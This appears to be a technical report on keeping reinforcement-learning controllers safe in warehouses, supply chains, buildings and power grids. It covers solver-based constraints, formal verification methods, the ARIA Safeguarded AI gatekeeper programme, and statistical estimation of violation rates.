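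A warehouse operator can also choose the size of the fleet. When each method used the fleet size and planning window that suited it best, the learned system outperformed the best alternative by 6% on one map and 4% on the other. On the crowded map, the learned system completed about 1,540 tasks with 100 robots but only about 1,360 with 120, so capping the number of robots is a simple way to protect against gridlock.

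The network may also help to clear a jam. In one simulated run, random rankings caused congestion by the 30th planning cycle. The researchers then switched to the learned rankings, and the number of completed tasks recovered. The network gave high priority to robots deep inside the jam, so the planner moved robots at the edge backwards to let the inner ones out.

All of this evidence comes from simulation, and MIT describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment". The simulated robots move in perfect sync and never brake late or break down. With 120 robots and five rankings, the system needed 0.96 to 0.99 seconds of computing time per cycle, just under the researchers' one-second limit.

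The simulation also includes no people, and neither publication reports a test with workers on the floor. If someone walked into an aisle, the planner could treat the aisle as blocked only from the next cycle, after the robots had carried out the rest of their five steps. Robots that share space with people therefore need their own sensors and an emergency stop that works independently of the network and the planner.

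### Storage limits in inventory control

An agent that minimises cost but ignores capacity may send all goods to the cheapest warehouse until it overflows. Burtea and Tsay give this example in *Safe Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Using Deterministic Optimization of Trained Neural Networks*.

Suppose a company ships 100 pallets a week to two warehouses. Storage costs €2 per pallet at warehouse A and €5 at warehouse B. Warehouse A has room for 400 pallets, holds 290 and sells 60 a week. Deliveries take three weeks and arrive at the end of the week, so another 200 pallets are already on their way to A.

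If the agent keeps sending everything to A, the stock there rises by 40 a week and reaches 370 after two weeks, which still looks safe. But two more deliveries of 100 are on the way, so even if the agent then stops sending goods to A, the stock rises to 410 and then 450 before it falls.

The limit therefore has to apply to the predicted stock when today's shipment arrives. If x is the number of pallets that the agent sends to A today, the condition is

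290 + 200 − 3 × 60 + x ≤ 400

which gives x ≤ 90. The cheapest permitted plan sends 90 pallets to A and 10 to B and costs €230, compared with €200 for sending everything to A. A check on today's stock alone would have allowed all 100, because 290 + 100 is less than 400.

The condition's reliability depends on the accuracy of its sales forecast. To allow for sales as low as 50 a week, the company must send at most 60 pallets to A, which raises the cost to €320. If B then has room for only 30, at least 70 pallets must go to A, so no plan satisfies both limits. The company should decide in advance what to do in that case, such as buying less or renting extra space.

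#### Putting the trained network into the optimisation problem

In this example the solver needs only two prices. In a larger supply chain, the value of a shipment depends on future demand at many sites. A *critic*, a network that predicts the return from taking action a in state s, can learn to estimate it. Burtea and Tsay's method, SAFE, trains a critic and then solves

maximise Q(s, a) subject to the storage limits

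where Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction. To do this, software has to translate the network into equations. Many networks consist of simple units that output y = max(0, u) for an input u. A standard translation uses a variable z that is either 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

y ≥ u, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u + M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz

These conditions force y to equal u when z is 1 and zero when z is 0. With one such set for every unit, a solver can search for the permitted action with the highest predicted return. Errors in the critic's predictions may still lead the solver to select a permitted action that isn't the best one, but they cannot lead it to select an action outside the limits.

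Burtea and Tsay tested SAFE on a simulated three-level supply chain with random demand. SAFE was the only one of five methods that incurred no penalties after training. It earned 16% less than an ordinary policy network trained on the same critic's predictions, and about 2% more than CPO. The constraints covered only storage, so guaranteeing a level of service would require a separate constraint.

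When hundreds or thousands of products share a warehouse, their combined orders also have to fit within its capacity. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) uses a second network, the coordinator, to steer a learned buying policy towards the shared limit. In tests on historical data, this method kept to the limits better than conventional baselines. Unlike a solver, the coordinator does not guarantee that the orders will fit.

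### Live comparisons in dispatch and stock ordering

The ride-hailing company DiDi combines a learning agent with a solver. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how the agent estimates V(s), the income that a driver at location s can expect for the rest of the day. Every two seconds, a solver matches open requests to free drivers. Leaving out the weights on the terms, its score for a trip from s to s′ is

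chance of completion × (fare + γV(s′) − V(s) − penalty for a long pickup)

Suppose a driver's current location is worth 65, γ is 1, and two possible trips have the same pickup distance and are certain to be completed. Before the pickup penalty, a trip to a suburb worth 60 with a fare of 12 scores 7, while a trip to a centre worth 70 with a fare of 10 scores 15. The solver therefore tends to choose the trip with the lower fare. It never assigns one driver to two requests at once.

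DiDi tested the system for two weeks in five cities, alternating it with the control every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, ranging from −0.7% to +2.0% across cities. Drivers and passengers could cancel a match. Rawat reports commercial results, such as income and completed trips, but not accidents or drivers' working hours.

Two Chinese retailers have published live results for stock ordering. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a one-month trial at JD.com with 331 products in three snack categories. Xie and colleagues report results from Tmall, Alibaba's online shop. The main measure is turnover time, the average number of days a unit stays in stock.

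| Trial | Compared with | Turnover time | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com, September 2025 | Existing algorithm on a control group | 5.27 days shorter | In-stock rate up 2.29% |
| Tmall, July 2024, 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | 9.53 days shorter | Stock-out rate down 0.83% |
| Tmall, April 2025, all imported products | Simulation of the old system | 1 day shorter | No clear difference |
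| Tmall, April 2025, 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old system | 2 days shorter | No clear difference |

The largest improvement came from Alibaba's 2024 pilot, but this result is the least representative because Alibaba deliberately chose products with known problems, some of which might have improved anyway. The 2025 rollout covered far more products, but the old system ran only in simulation. The JD.com trial compared two systems in live use, but only for snacks and only for a month.

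#### Limits and overrides in the retail systems

At Tmall, the network chooses a target stock level, and a fixed formula turns it into an order:

order = max(target − stock − goods on the way, 0)

With a target of 500, a stock of 200 and 180 units on the way, the order is 120 units. The formula discourages large orders when stock is already high, but it is not a hard limit. Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to undo this effect, for example by raising the target whenever stock is high. Managers' goals for availability and turnover are weights in the reward, not limits.

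JD.com instead uses its optimiser before reinforcement learning, to produce reference decisions that reflect business constraints. The network learns from these decisions, and reinforcement learning then refines it. The network can still produce an infeasible order, even after learning from feasible ones. Zhao and colleagues also let experts guide the training for events such as promotions, but this guidance does not in itself allow them to stop an individual order.

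Since October 2025, a single policy has handled orders for all of Tmall's more than one million product-warehouse combinations, and Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks. The company's earlier reinforcement-learning system had a separate model for each group of products. A fault in a retrained network could now affect the whole range at once.

The inventory model that Xie and colleagues use for training has no limit on warehouse space. Their account of the rollout does not mention a capacity check, a fallback controller or anyone with the power to override an order. Such controls may exist, since the paper omits many details for confidentiality. Rawat advises treating the paper as first-hand industrial evidence rather than independently audited results. The published figures show that Tmall held less stock without a noticeable rise in stock-outs, but they do not include how often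 a warehouse ran out of space or staff had to correct an order.

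## Proving properties of a trained policy

Formal verification checks a trained policy in advance for every state in a stated set, whereas a shield checks one action at a time while the plant runs. Testing cannot cover every such state when readings vary continuously, because even a million test temperatures leave gaps between them.

Every proof about a trained policy depends on four things. The *property* is what must hold, such as "no room goes above 26 °C". The *set of states* defines the readings for which it must hold. The *plant model* predicts what happens after each command, including the disturbances that weather or demand can cause. If the model assumes outdoor temperatures of at most 40 °C, the proof doesn't apply to a day at 42 °C. The *time horizon* is how long the property must hold, which may be one decision, a day or indefinitely.

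| Method | What the engineer supplies besides the policy | What a proof can establish | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | A range for each reading | Commands stay within limits | One decision |
| Reachability | A plant model with bounded disturbances | The plant avoids unsafe states | A fixed number of steps, sometimes unlimited |
| Probabilistic model checking | A finite model with probabilities | The probability of a violation | Fixed or unlimited |
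| Certificates | A plant model and a suitable function | Safety, convergence or a cap on the probability of a violation | Fixed or unlimited |

### Bounds on a network's output

The simplest proofs concern the network alone. An engineer might want to show that a policy never requests heating in a room above 26 °C, or that a sensor error of 0.5 °F never moves a setpoint by more than 1 °F. The second property matters because, as Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, small changes in the input can lead a neural network to choose an unsafe action.

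Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

where ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. *Interval bounds* track the range of each quantity through the network. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first term lies between 0 and 0.5. The same holds for the second term, so the sum is at most 1.0, which does not prove the limit. The true maximum is only 0.5. The bound is too high because one term reaches 0.5 at x = 1 and the other at x = 0, while interval arithmetic allows both to happen together.

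Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 0.5. So the output is at most 0.5 across the whole range, which proves that it stays below the limit of 0.8.

A linear bound makes the split unnecessary. For u between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(u) lies on or below the line 0.5(u + 0.5). This bounds the first term by 0.5x and the second by 0.5(1 − x), so their sum is at most 0.5 for every x. This works because the linear bounds, unlike the intervals, preserve each term's dependence on x.

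Many verification tools use such bounds in a search called *branch and bound*. The tool first computes a bound for the whole range of inputs. If the bound is too high, the tool looks for a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the limit, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming that a particular unit is on (u above zero) or off. It repeats the process for each part and drops the parts it has proved. If the tool runs out of time first, that is not evidence that the policy is safe or unsafe.

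The search is slow because the number of cases can double with every unit. A policy with 256 units has up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁷⁷. Splitting the inputs can be just as slow, since halving the range of each of 84 readings once gives about 2 × 10²⁵ boxes. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Narrow input ranges are usually easier to check, because most units then stay either on or off across the whole range.

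A solver can also find a trained network's exact maximum output with the equations that Burtea and Tsay used to put such a network into an optimisation problem. But the 0-or-1 variables in those equations represent the same on/off choices, so the worst case is no better.

### Following the network and the plant together

Limits on commands do not show how the plant will respond. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set of states and calculates a set containing every state the plant could reach at the next step, then repeats this for later steps. The policy is safe over the chosen horizon if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

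Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and its target in °C. The policy requests a correction equal to x, the equipment delivers half of it within one step, and the weather adds or removes up to 0.2 °C. The next difference is

x′ = x − 0.5 × (requested correction) + w

with w between −0.2 and 0.2. Because the requested correction equals x, this simplifies to x′ = 0.5x + w. A tool that bounds the network and the plant separately loses this relationship. It allows for a room that is 1 °C too warm and a policy that heats it as if it were 1 °C too cold. The table shows the largest difference from the target under each method, starting from at most 1 °C.

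| Step | Network and plant together | Network and plant separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 4.33 |

The room settles, but the separate bounds grow until they are useless. Real plants are harder to analyze because their equations rarely simplify so neatly. Each approximation error also carries over to the next step, and a day of five-minute decisions has 288 steps.

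The joint calculation also shows that every room that starts within 1 °C of its target is within 0.7 °C of it one step later. The room is then still in the starting set, so the same argument applies to every later step. A set that the plant never leaves once inside is called *forward invariant*. Proving invariance requires calculating only one step, but the result holds over an unlimited horizon.

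### Calculating probabilities in a finite model

Reachability analysis covers the worst case, which may be very rare and impossible for any policy to pass. Operators may then prefer to know the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates this probability from a model with a finite number of states. Once the policy is fixed, each state has known probabilities of leading to each possible next state.

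Suppose a site's backup battery is high, low or empty. A high battery has a 10% chance of being low an hour later. When it is low, the policy starts a generator. An hour later the battery is high with a probability of 95%, still low with 4% and empty with 1%. Let h(n) and l(n) be the probabilities of an empty battery within n hours, starting from high and from low. Then

h(n + 1) = 0.9 h(n) + 0.1 l(n)

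l(n + 1) = 0.95 h(n) + 0.04 l(n) + 0.01

Both start at zero. After two hours h is 0.1%, and after 24 hours it is 2.2%. These values are exact for the model and need no random trials, but they depend on estimated probabilities. If the chance of going from low to empty is really 2% and the chance of staying low is 3%, the daily risk is 4.2%.

The main difficulty is turning a real plant into a finite model. An engineer can divide each temperature range into cells, but the network may choose different actions within one cell, and the model must allow for all of them. The number of states grows quickly with the number of quantities tracked, as it does for shields computed in advance. Engineers therefore keep only a few quantities, and the result applies to that reduced model.

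### Certificates that are learned and then checked

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions that imply the desired property. The conditions involve only one step, so a checker does not have to follow the plant through time.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a plant approaches its target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the room example without weather, x halves at each step, so x² falls to a quarter of its value and is a Lyapunov function.

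A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that proves a plant never enters an unsafe state. It is zero or negative in the starting states and positive in the unsafe ones, and no step takes it from zero or below to a positive value. With the weather included, |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate for rooms that start within 1 °C of the target. Shields use barrier functions on the same principle to filter actions, but here the policy must satisfy the condition without a filter.

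For plants with random dynamics, a *supermartingale certificate* bounds the probability of failure. The certificate is a function of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the certificate's value in the initial state.

Suppose a battery holds up to 20 units, and at each five-minute step it gains one unit with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3. A natural candidate for bounding the probability that it runs out is (1/2)ᵏ, where k is the number of units left. This value is 1 when the battery is empty. A gain halves it and a loss doubles it, so the average next value equals the present one (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1). If this held at every charge level, the probability of ever running out from ten units would be at most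 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

A checker would reject this candidate because of one state. A full battery cannot gain a unit, so from there the average value rises by a third. The rejection is correct, since a battery that runs forever will sooner or later lose enough units in a row to run out. The engineer can repair the certificate by allowing a small rise c at each step, which gives

probability of failure within N steps ≤ starting value + c × N

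Here c is a third of (1/2)²⁰, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The bound is 0.11% for a day and 3.4% for a year.

Few plants are simple enough for an engineer to guess a certificate. A program can instead train a second neural network to meet the conditions at sampled states. A verification tool then searches for states where the conditions fail, and the program adds these to the training data and repeats the cycle. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a British research programme, Ammann calls this a promising alternative where a direct proof may be out of reach, such as a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The training need not be trustworthy, because the verification tool rejects a bad certificate. But the tool has to bound the policy, the plant model and the certificate together, so large networks still take a lot of computation to check. A failed search for a certificate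 does not show that the policy is unsafe.

### A certified heating and cooling policy

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, report a proof for a building controller. They simulated eight experimental houses at a research site in Morocco. Every ten minutes, a network with two layers of 128 units takes 84 readings and chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for each of eight zones. They wanted to prove that every zone stays between 20 and 26 °C.

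Their method uses *Lipschitz constants*. A function has the Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. The simulator produces records of states and the temperatures that followed. For a state without a record, the method takes the nearest recorded state and calculates how far the next temperatures could differ. The largest possible difference is the *buffer* r:

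r = L_z·ε_z + L_o·ε_o + L_u·L_π·ε_x + L_w·ε_w

Each ε is a distance to the nearest record. Each L is a sensitivity, L_u of the plant to commands and L_π of the policy to its readings.

| Source of the difference | Sensitivity | Distance to the nearest record | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures (z) | 34.6 | 0.0107 | 0.372 °C |
| Other readings, such as weather and occupancy (o) | 310.0 | 0.00089 | 0.277 °C |
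| The policy's commands (u) | 13.5 × 8.3 | 0.00296 | 0.332 °C |
| Disturbances (w) | 160.3 | 0.00010 | 0.016 °C |

The buffer r is 0.997 °C. If every recorded next temperature is at least that far inside the comfort band, which means between about 21 and 25 °C, then the next temperatures for all other states are also within the band. The recorded temperatures can meet this condition only if r is less than 3 °C, half the width of the band. The reported safety margin of 2.003 °C is the difference between 3 and 0.997. It measures how much larger the buffer could be before the proof became impossible, not how far the rooms stayed from their limits.

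One of several weak points in the proof is that the published check is weaker than the condition it is meant to confirm. The theorem requires temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25 °C, but Ziadi and colleagues report that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C throughout the simulated year.

Only the network's constant, 8.298, is a calculated upper bound. It comes from an optimisation method, LipSDP, and multiplying separate bounds for each layer would have given 19.767. The researchers estimated the plant's sensitivities as the largest ratios they found in simulated data, so the true values may be higher. If they were three times as large, r would be 2.99 °C, and every recorded temperature would have to lie within about 0.01 °C of 23 °C. Some of the estimates may also be far too high. A sensitivity of 34.6 means that a room 0.1 °C warmer now could be 3.5 °C warmer in ten minutes, which is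 physically implausible.

The distances cause the most serious problem. The theorem requires every state in the safe set to have a record nearby, but Ziadi and colleagues calculated each distance from the records alone, as the largest gap between any record and its nearest neighbour. Suppose the recorded temperatures are 20.00, 20.01, 25.00 and 25.01 °C. Each has a neighbour within 0.01 °C, yet a room at 22.5 °C is 2.5 °C from the nearest record. Covering all combinations of eight temperatures between 20 and 26 °C at a distance of 0.0107 °C would take at least 4 × 10¹⁹ records, but a simulated year has only 52,560 steps. At best, the certificate covers states very close to those visited in the simulation, which used typical weather and fixed daily schedules.

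The researchers also retrained the agent for the certification, with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, so the study's main performance figures describe other policies. The original PPO agent used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based controller and had at least one zone outside the comfort band in 15.4% of steps. The SAC agent used 27.6% less energy but had at least one zone outside the band in 37.8% of steps. Ziadi and colleagues give no energy figure for the certified policy and no running time for the certification, which they carry out once after training. They found that more weight on energy made the policy more sensitive and widened the gaps between records, so a policy that saves more energy may be harder to certify.

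### Verification during training and on power grids

One way to prepare for verification during training is to change the reward so that the policy becomes smoother. A more direct way would be to run a verifier after every round and train the agent on the counterexamples it finds. Marzari and colleagues say this is difficult because someone has to write the safety properties by hand and the calculation takes too long. If one check took ten minutes, checking 500 rounds would take about three and a half days.

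For power grids, they propose a substitute that needs less computation but provides no proofs. During training, a program collects states in which the agent's actions made the grid unstable. Some later episodes start from these states instead of random ones, so the agent gets more practice where it has failed. The share of such episodes gradually falls to zero. Unlike a verifier, which would search the whole set of states, this method finds only failures that occur during training.

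Marzari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with six substations, four generators and three loads, where the agent adjusts generation through six continuous commands. A violation occurs when a line carries more than 95% of its capacity. Over 50 runs per method, agents with the extra practice had fewer violations and higher returns than agents trained with the same algorithms without it. The method also improved the balance between reward and violations for agents trained with a multiplier. These results are averages, and the researchers report no proof for any of the trained policies, even on this small grid.

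### The gatekeeper proposal

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aimed to make proof a condition for using AI in critical systems. Its funding call described "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). An AI's plan or controller would be used only after passing a check against a formal model.

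ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, written by the start-up HASH, describes the three main components. A *world model* represents the plant or supply chain mathematically, including its uncertainties. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.

In a post for the ARIA SgAI Notebook, the programme's research blog, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH applies this to a delayed shipment of vaccines whose container is warming up. The controller can continue the journey, pause in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock. Its objective is to reduce waste, delay, cost and shortages. The specification contains rules that the controller must not break, except with a small stated probability, such as never delivering a batch that has failed or still needs a quality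 assessment. It also needs a liveness rule, for example that patients eventually receive their vaccines.

The world model in this example is a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token might represent a batch of vaccine, and the places might represent a factory, a lorry and a warehouse. ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026) explains how to add detail to the net. Tokens can carry data such as an expiry date, and a rule can block shipment unless the product has more than 365 days left before it expires. Events can happen after random delays, and a quantity such as freshness can change continuously while a token stays in one place. Software can simulate plans or search the net for forbidden states and deadlocks.

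#### Demonstrations and current status

HASH interviewed more than 80 supply chain professionals at over 40 biopharmaceutical companies and described six possible applications, including temperature control, production planning and the response to disruptions. It planned pilots with companies for 2026. It recommends starting with combining data, monitoring and prediction, then moving to advice that people approve, and finally to automated action. HASH's report describes proposed systems and includes no verified controller.

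The programme's energy work includes SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with reinforcement learning. *ARIA SAGEflex*, from the university's Power Systems Architecture Lab (PSAL), lists two main results: a method for coordinating many devices within network limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise grid frequency by adjusting their processors' power. Both are control methods, not proofs about a trained policy.

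In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for that work into verification tools instead. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

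Applications to physical systems also lost funding. ARIA (2024) had planned £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and £8.4 million for a second. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency cancelled the second phase for physical systems and now focuses on cybersecurity, while the first-phase projects continue to their planned end. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA also funds theoretical work, including a project on supermartingale certificates, and Ammann still names energy and supply chains as later applications. The change makes a demonstration on a physical plant less likely in the near term, but it is not evidence that gatekeepers fail on such plants.

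### When the plant departs from the model

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof about a model gives no assurance where the real plant behaves differently. For example, if the model omits the scale that builds up in a chiller, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the plant can break the limit.

Vilkinsons argues that supply chains suit formal models because stocks, routes and orders have a clear structure, and that historical tests cannot include every combination of failures. But HASH's interviews suggest that the numbers and rules in such a model are hard to obtain, because planners keep much of their reasoning in their heads, planning settings often differ from what happens in practice, and suppliers may refuse to share data.

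One reply is to include the model's error in the proof. In the room example, a room within 1 °C of its target will be at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 °C from it at the next step. The proof therefore still holds if the model is wrong by up to 0.3 °C per step. If the error is larger, the room may leave the safe set.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies this idea to an imagined office building. The grid operator asks for a 120 kW reduction in demand on a summer afternoon. An agent proposes to let the rooms warm up, and a verifier checks the proposal against the pessimistic end of the stated error range. The agent then reduces demand by 120 kW instead of 150, with some cooling in advance. An audit enforces the building's carbon limit afterwards, because the carbon forecast is more uncertain than the thermal model and the limit is not checked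 beforehand.

Another reply is to monitor the assumptions while the plant runs. Ammann proposes checking whether new observations are consistent with the model. She also describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. In the room example, the monitor compares each new temperature with the model's prediction, and a gap of more than 0.2 °C means an assumption has failed.

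The monitor detects the failure only after it has happened, so the plant needs a safety margin to recover. While the assumptions hold, a room that starts within 0.4 °C of its target stays within that range, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. From there, a single disturbance of up to 0.8 °C leaves the room within the 1 °C limit, and the fallback controller can take over at the next step. A room at the edge of the limit would exceed it after a disturbance of only 0.6 °C.

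Runtime monitors and proofs that assume an error bound both still need data from the real plant. A drifting sensor can give a monitor false readings as easily as it can a shield. If engineers estimate the error bound from past measurements, the proof is only as reliable as the statistical evidence for that bound.

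## Estimating violation rates from simulations and logs

Many plants have no model that a verifier can handle, so operators also need to estimate the *violation rate*, which is how often a policy breaks a requirement. They can run the policy many times in a simulator, or use the old controller's logs to estimate how the new policy would have done. Both methods give a rate with a margin of error, and neither guarantees that the policy will meet the requirement.

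### Designing the test

The test days must not have been used to train the policy or to choose it. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that each break a limit on 5% of days, and tries them all on the same 30 days. Each policy has a 21% chance of having no violations (0.95³⁰), so about four of them will have none by luck. If the engineer picks one of these and reports its results on the same 30 days, the reported violation rate will be zero instead of 5%.

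Liebeskind and colleagues avoided this problem in their heat-pump study. They fixed ten two-week episodes in advance, each after a week's warm-up, and used five to choose the algorithms' settings and the other five for the final results. Training episodes started on days outside all ten. They trained each learning agent five times with different random seeds, because the quality of the learned policy can vary by chance between runs. They excluded the summer, when the house needs almost no heating, so the reported results cover three episodes, or 42 days.

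A test can also include weather unlike anything in training. *One Agent per Zone* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, trained its agents on a typical New York year. It then tested them on five altered versions of that year and on years from a hot site in Arizona and a cool one in Washington State. Learning was switched off so that the agents could not adapt during the test. Training on more varied weather helps but does not replace such a test, because *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that varied training does not prevent worse performance in unseen conditions.

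The existing controller should be tested on the same days as the agent. Suppose the weather gives daily energy use a standard deviation of 200 kWh, but the difference between two controllers on the same day has a standard deviation of only 20 kWh. Comparing them on separate days would then take 200 times as many days per controller for the same precision. Testing both under identical conditions is easy in a simulator, but *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) used a real house and had to compare days from different winters.

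Finally, the test needs to include faults, such as a drifting sensor, a generator that fails to start or a wrong forecast. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) lowered the forecasts of cooling demand by about 5% to 12% but scored the controllers on the true demand. Model predictive control was the only method that left some demand unmet, because it had planned with almost no margin. The study tested only one pattern of forecast error, but the result shows why the conventional controller should go through the fault tests too.

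### What benchmark scores leave out

Most benchmarks report the average return and the average constraint cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies for 100 new episodes each in simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and also calculated the average cost of the ten worst episodes. Across five standard algorithms, this worst-episode average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average, so the average cost would have been enough to show that they were unsafe. The exception was CPO on one task, where the cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in the ten worst episodes.

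Measuring the worst cases takes many episodes. *BCPPO* (2026) tests each policy on 20 episodes, so its figure for the worst 5% is the highest cost observed. A failure that occurs in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of not appearing in a 20-episode test.

Scores relative to a baseline can hide a trade-off between energy and safety. *Building2Building* divides the agent's return by that of a conventional controller. Suppose the conventional controller's return is −100, with penalties of 80 for energy and 20 for discomfort, and the agent's is −90, with penalties of 60 and 30. The ratio of 0.9 looks like an improvement, although the discomfort penalty has risen by half.

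Benchmarks for power grids often report how long an agent keeps the grid running, but not why it fails. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 failures of three agents in a simulated grid and found that they fell into five groups. A model predicted the type of failure in advance with 82% accuracy. Engineers can sort failures this way to tell whether a new version of an agent has fixed a weakness or replaced it with another.

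### The bound for a test without violations

A good policy may have no violations at all in a test, but its true violation rate may still be above zero. Suppose it breaks a limit on a share p of days, independently from day to day. The probability of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

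For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any policy with a higher violation rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

| Clean days in the test | Highest daily rate still plausible | Days with a violation per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11 |
| 365 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 3,650 | 0.08% | 0.3 |
| 10,900 | 0.03% | 0.1 |

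A hundred days without a violation, as in the microgrid study by Nekoei and colleagues, are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3% a day. To show a rate below one violation in ten years, an operator needs about 10,900 violation-free days, or 30 years of simulated operation. If one violation occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the test has to last about 17,300 days.

The same formula applies to training runs. If an engineer trains five policies with different seeds and all five are safe, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe policy (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Operators should therefore test every retrained policy separately instead of relying on the training method's record.

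### Correlated days and simulator error

The bound assumes independent days, but hot days come in spells and a fault can last for a week. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of days by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of days in a block and ρ is the correlation between days in the same block. For ten blocks of ten days with a correlation of 0.2, 100 days count as about 36 independent days, and the bound rises from 3% to 8%. If the days in a block always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent observations, and up to 26% of such blocks could contain violations. Running ten agents on the same 100 days does not produce 1,000 independent days, because the agents face the same weather.

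Computing time is rarely the obstacle to a longer test. In the microgrid study, each one-minute step of the shield took less than 0.05 seconds, so 10,900 days would take about nine days on one processor. Weather data are scarcer. The study had only one year of records, so a test of that length would use each recorded day about 30 times. *One Agent per Zone* added variety by randomly changing temperature and humidity, but all its altered years are still based on the same original year.

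A longer simulation cannot correct an error in the simulator. Suppose a real pump fails once in 1,000 days and each failure causes a violation, but the simulated pump never fails. The policy may run for 10,900 simulated days without a violation and then break the limit three or four times in ten years of real operation. Engineers can look for such errors by simulating the existing controller and comparing its simulated violations with those in the logs. If the logs show 12 violations in 1,000 days and the simulator produces two under the same weather, the simulator underestimates the violation rate.

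With a few real trials, engineers can also correct the simulator's results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* to robots:

estimate = average over many simulated cases + average of (real − simulated) over the paired cases

Suppose the supply water's daily peak temperature averages 43.8 °F over 5,000 simulated days. Engineers also run 30 days both in the simulator and on the plant, and the real peak is 0.4 °F higher on average. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 44.2 °F. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 °F from day to day, its average has a standard error of about 0.09 °F. This method works well for averages but not for rare violations, because 30 real days will probably contain none, and engineers then can't estimate the simulator's error in the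 violation rate.

### Searching for rare failures

*Importance sampling* makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a site loses power only if both of its generators fail to start on the same day, and each fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A blackout has a probability of one in a million. The engineer raises each failure probability to 1 in 10, so about 100 of 10,000 simulated days end in a blackout. The engineer then weights each blackout by (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001, the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million days for the same precision.

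In general, if f(z) is the true probability of a simulated history z and g(z) its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate is the average of

(1 if z ends in failure, otherwise 0) × f(z)/g(z)

The best g would produce only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Nobody can construct it directly, because that requires knowing the failure probability in advance. The *cross-entropy method* approximates it by simulating some runs, picking those that came closest to failure, changing g to make similar runs more likely, and repeating.

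Suppose a site's daily peak demand averages 320 kW with a standard deviation of 40 kW, and its supply fails above 520 kW. If demand follows a normal distribution, this happens about once in 3.5 million days. The method takes the highest 10% of simulated days, calculates their average with the weights f/g, and uses it as the average demand in the next simulation. The average rises from 320 to 390, then 453 and 512 kW. At 512 kW, more than 10% of the simulated days exceed 520 kW, so the last step keeps all of those days and raises the average to 527 kW. More than half of the simulated days now end in failure, and simulating 1,000 more gives an estimate of the true probability with a relative standard error of about 8%.

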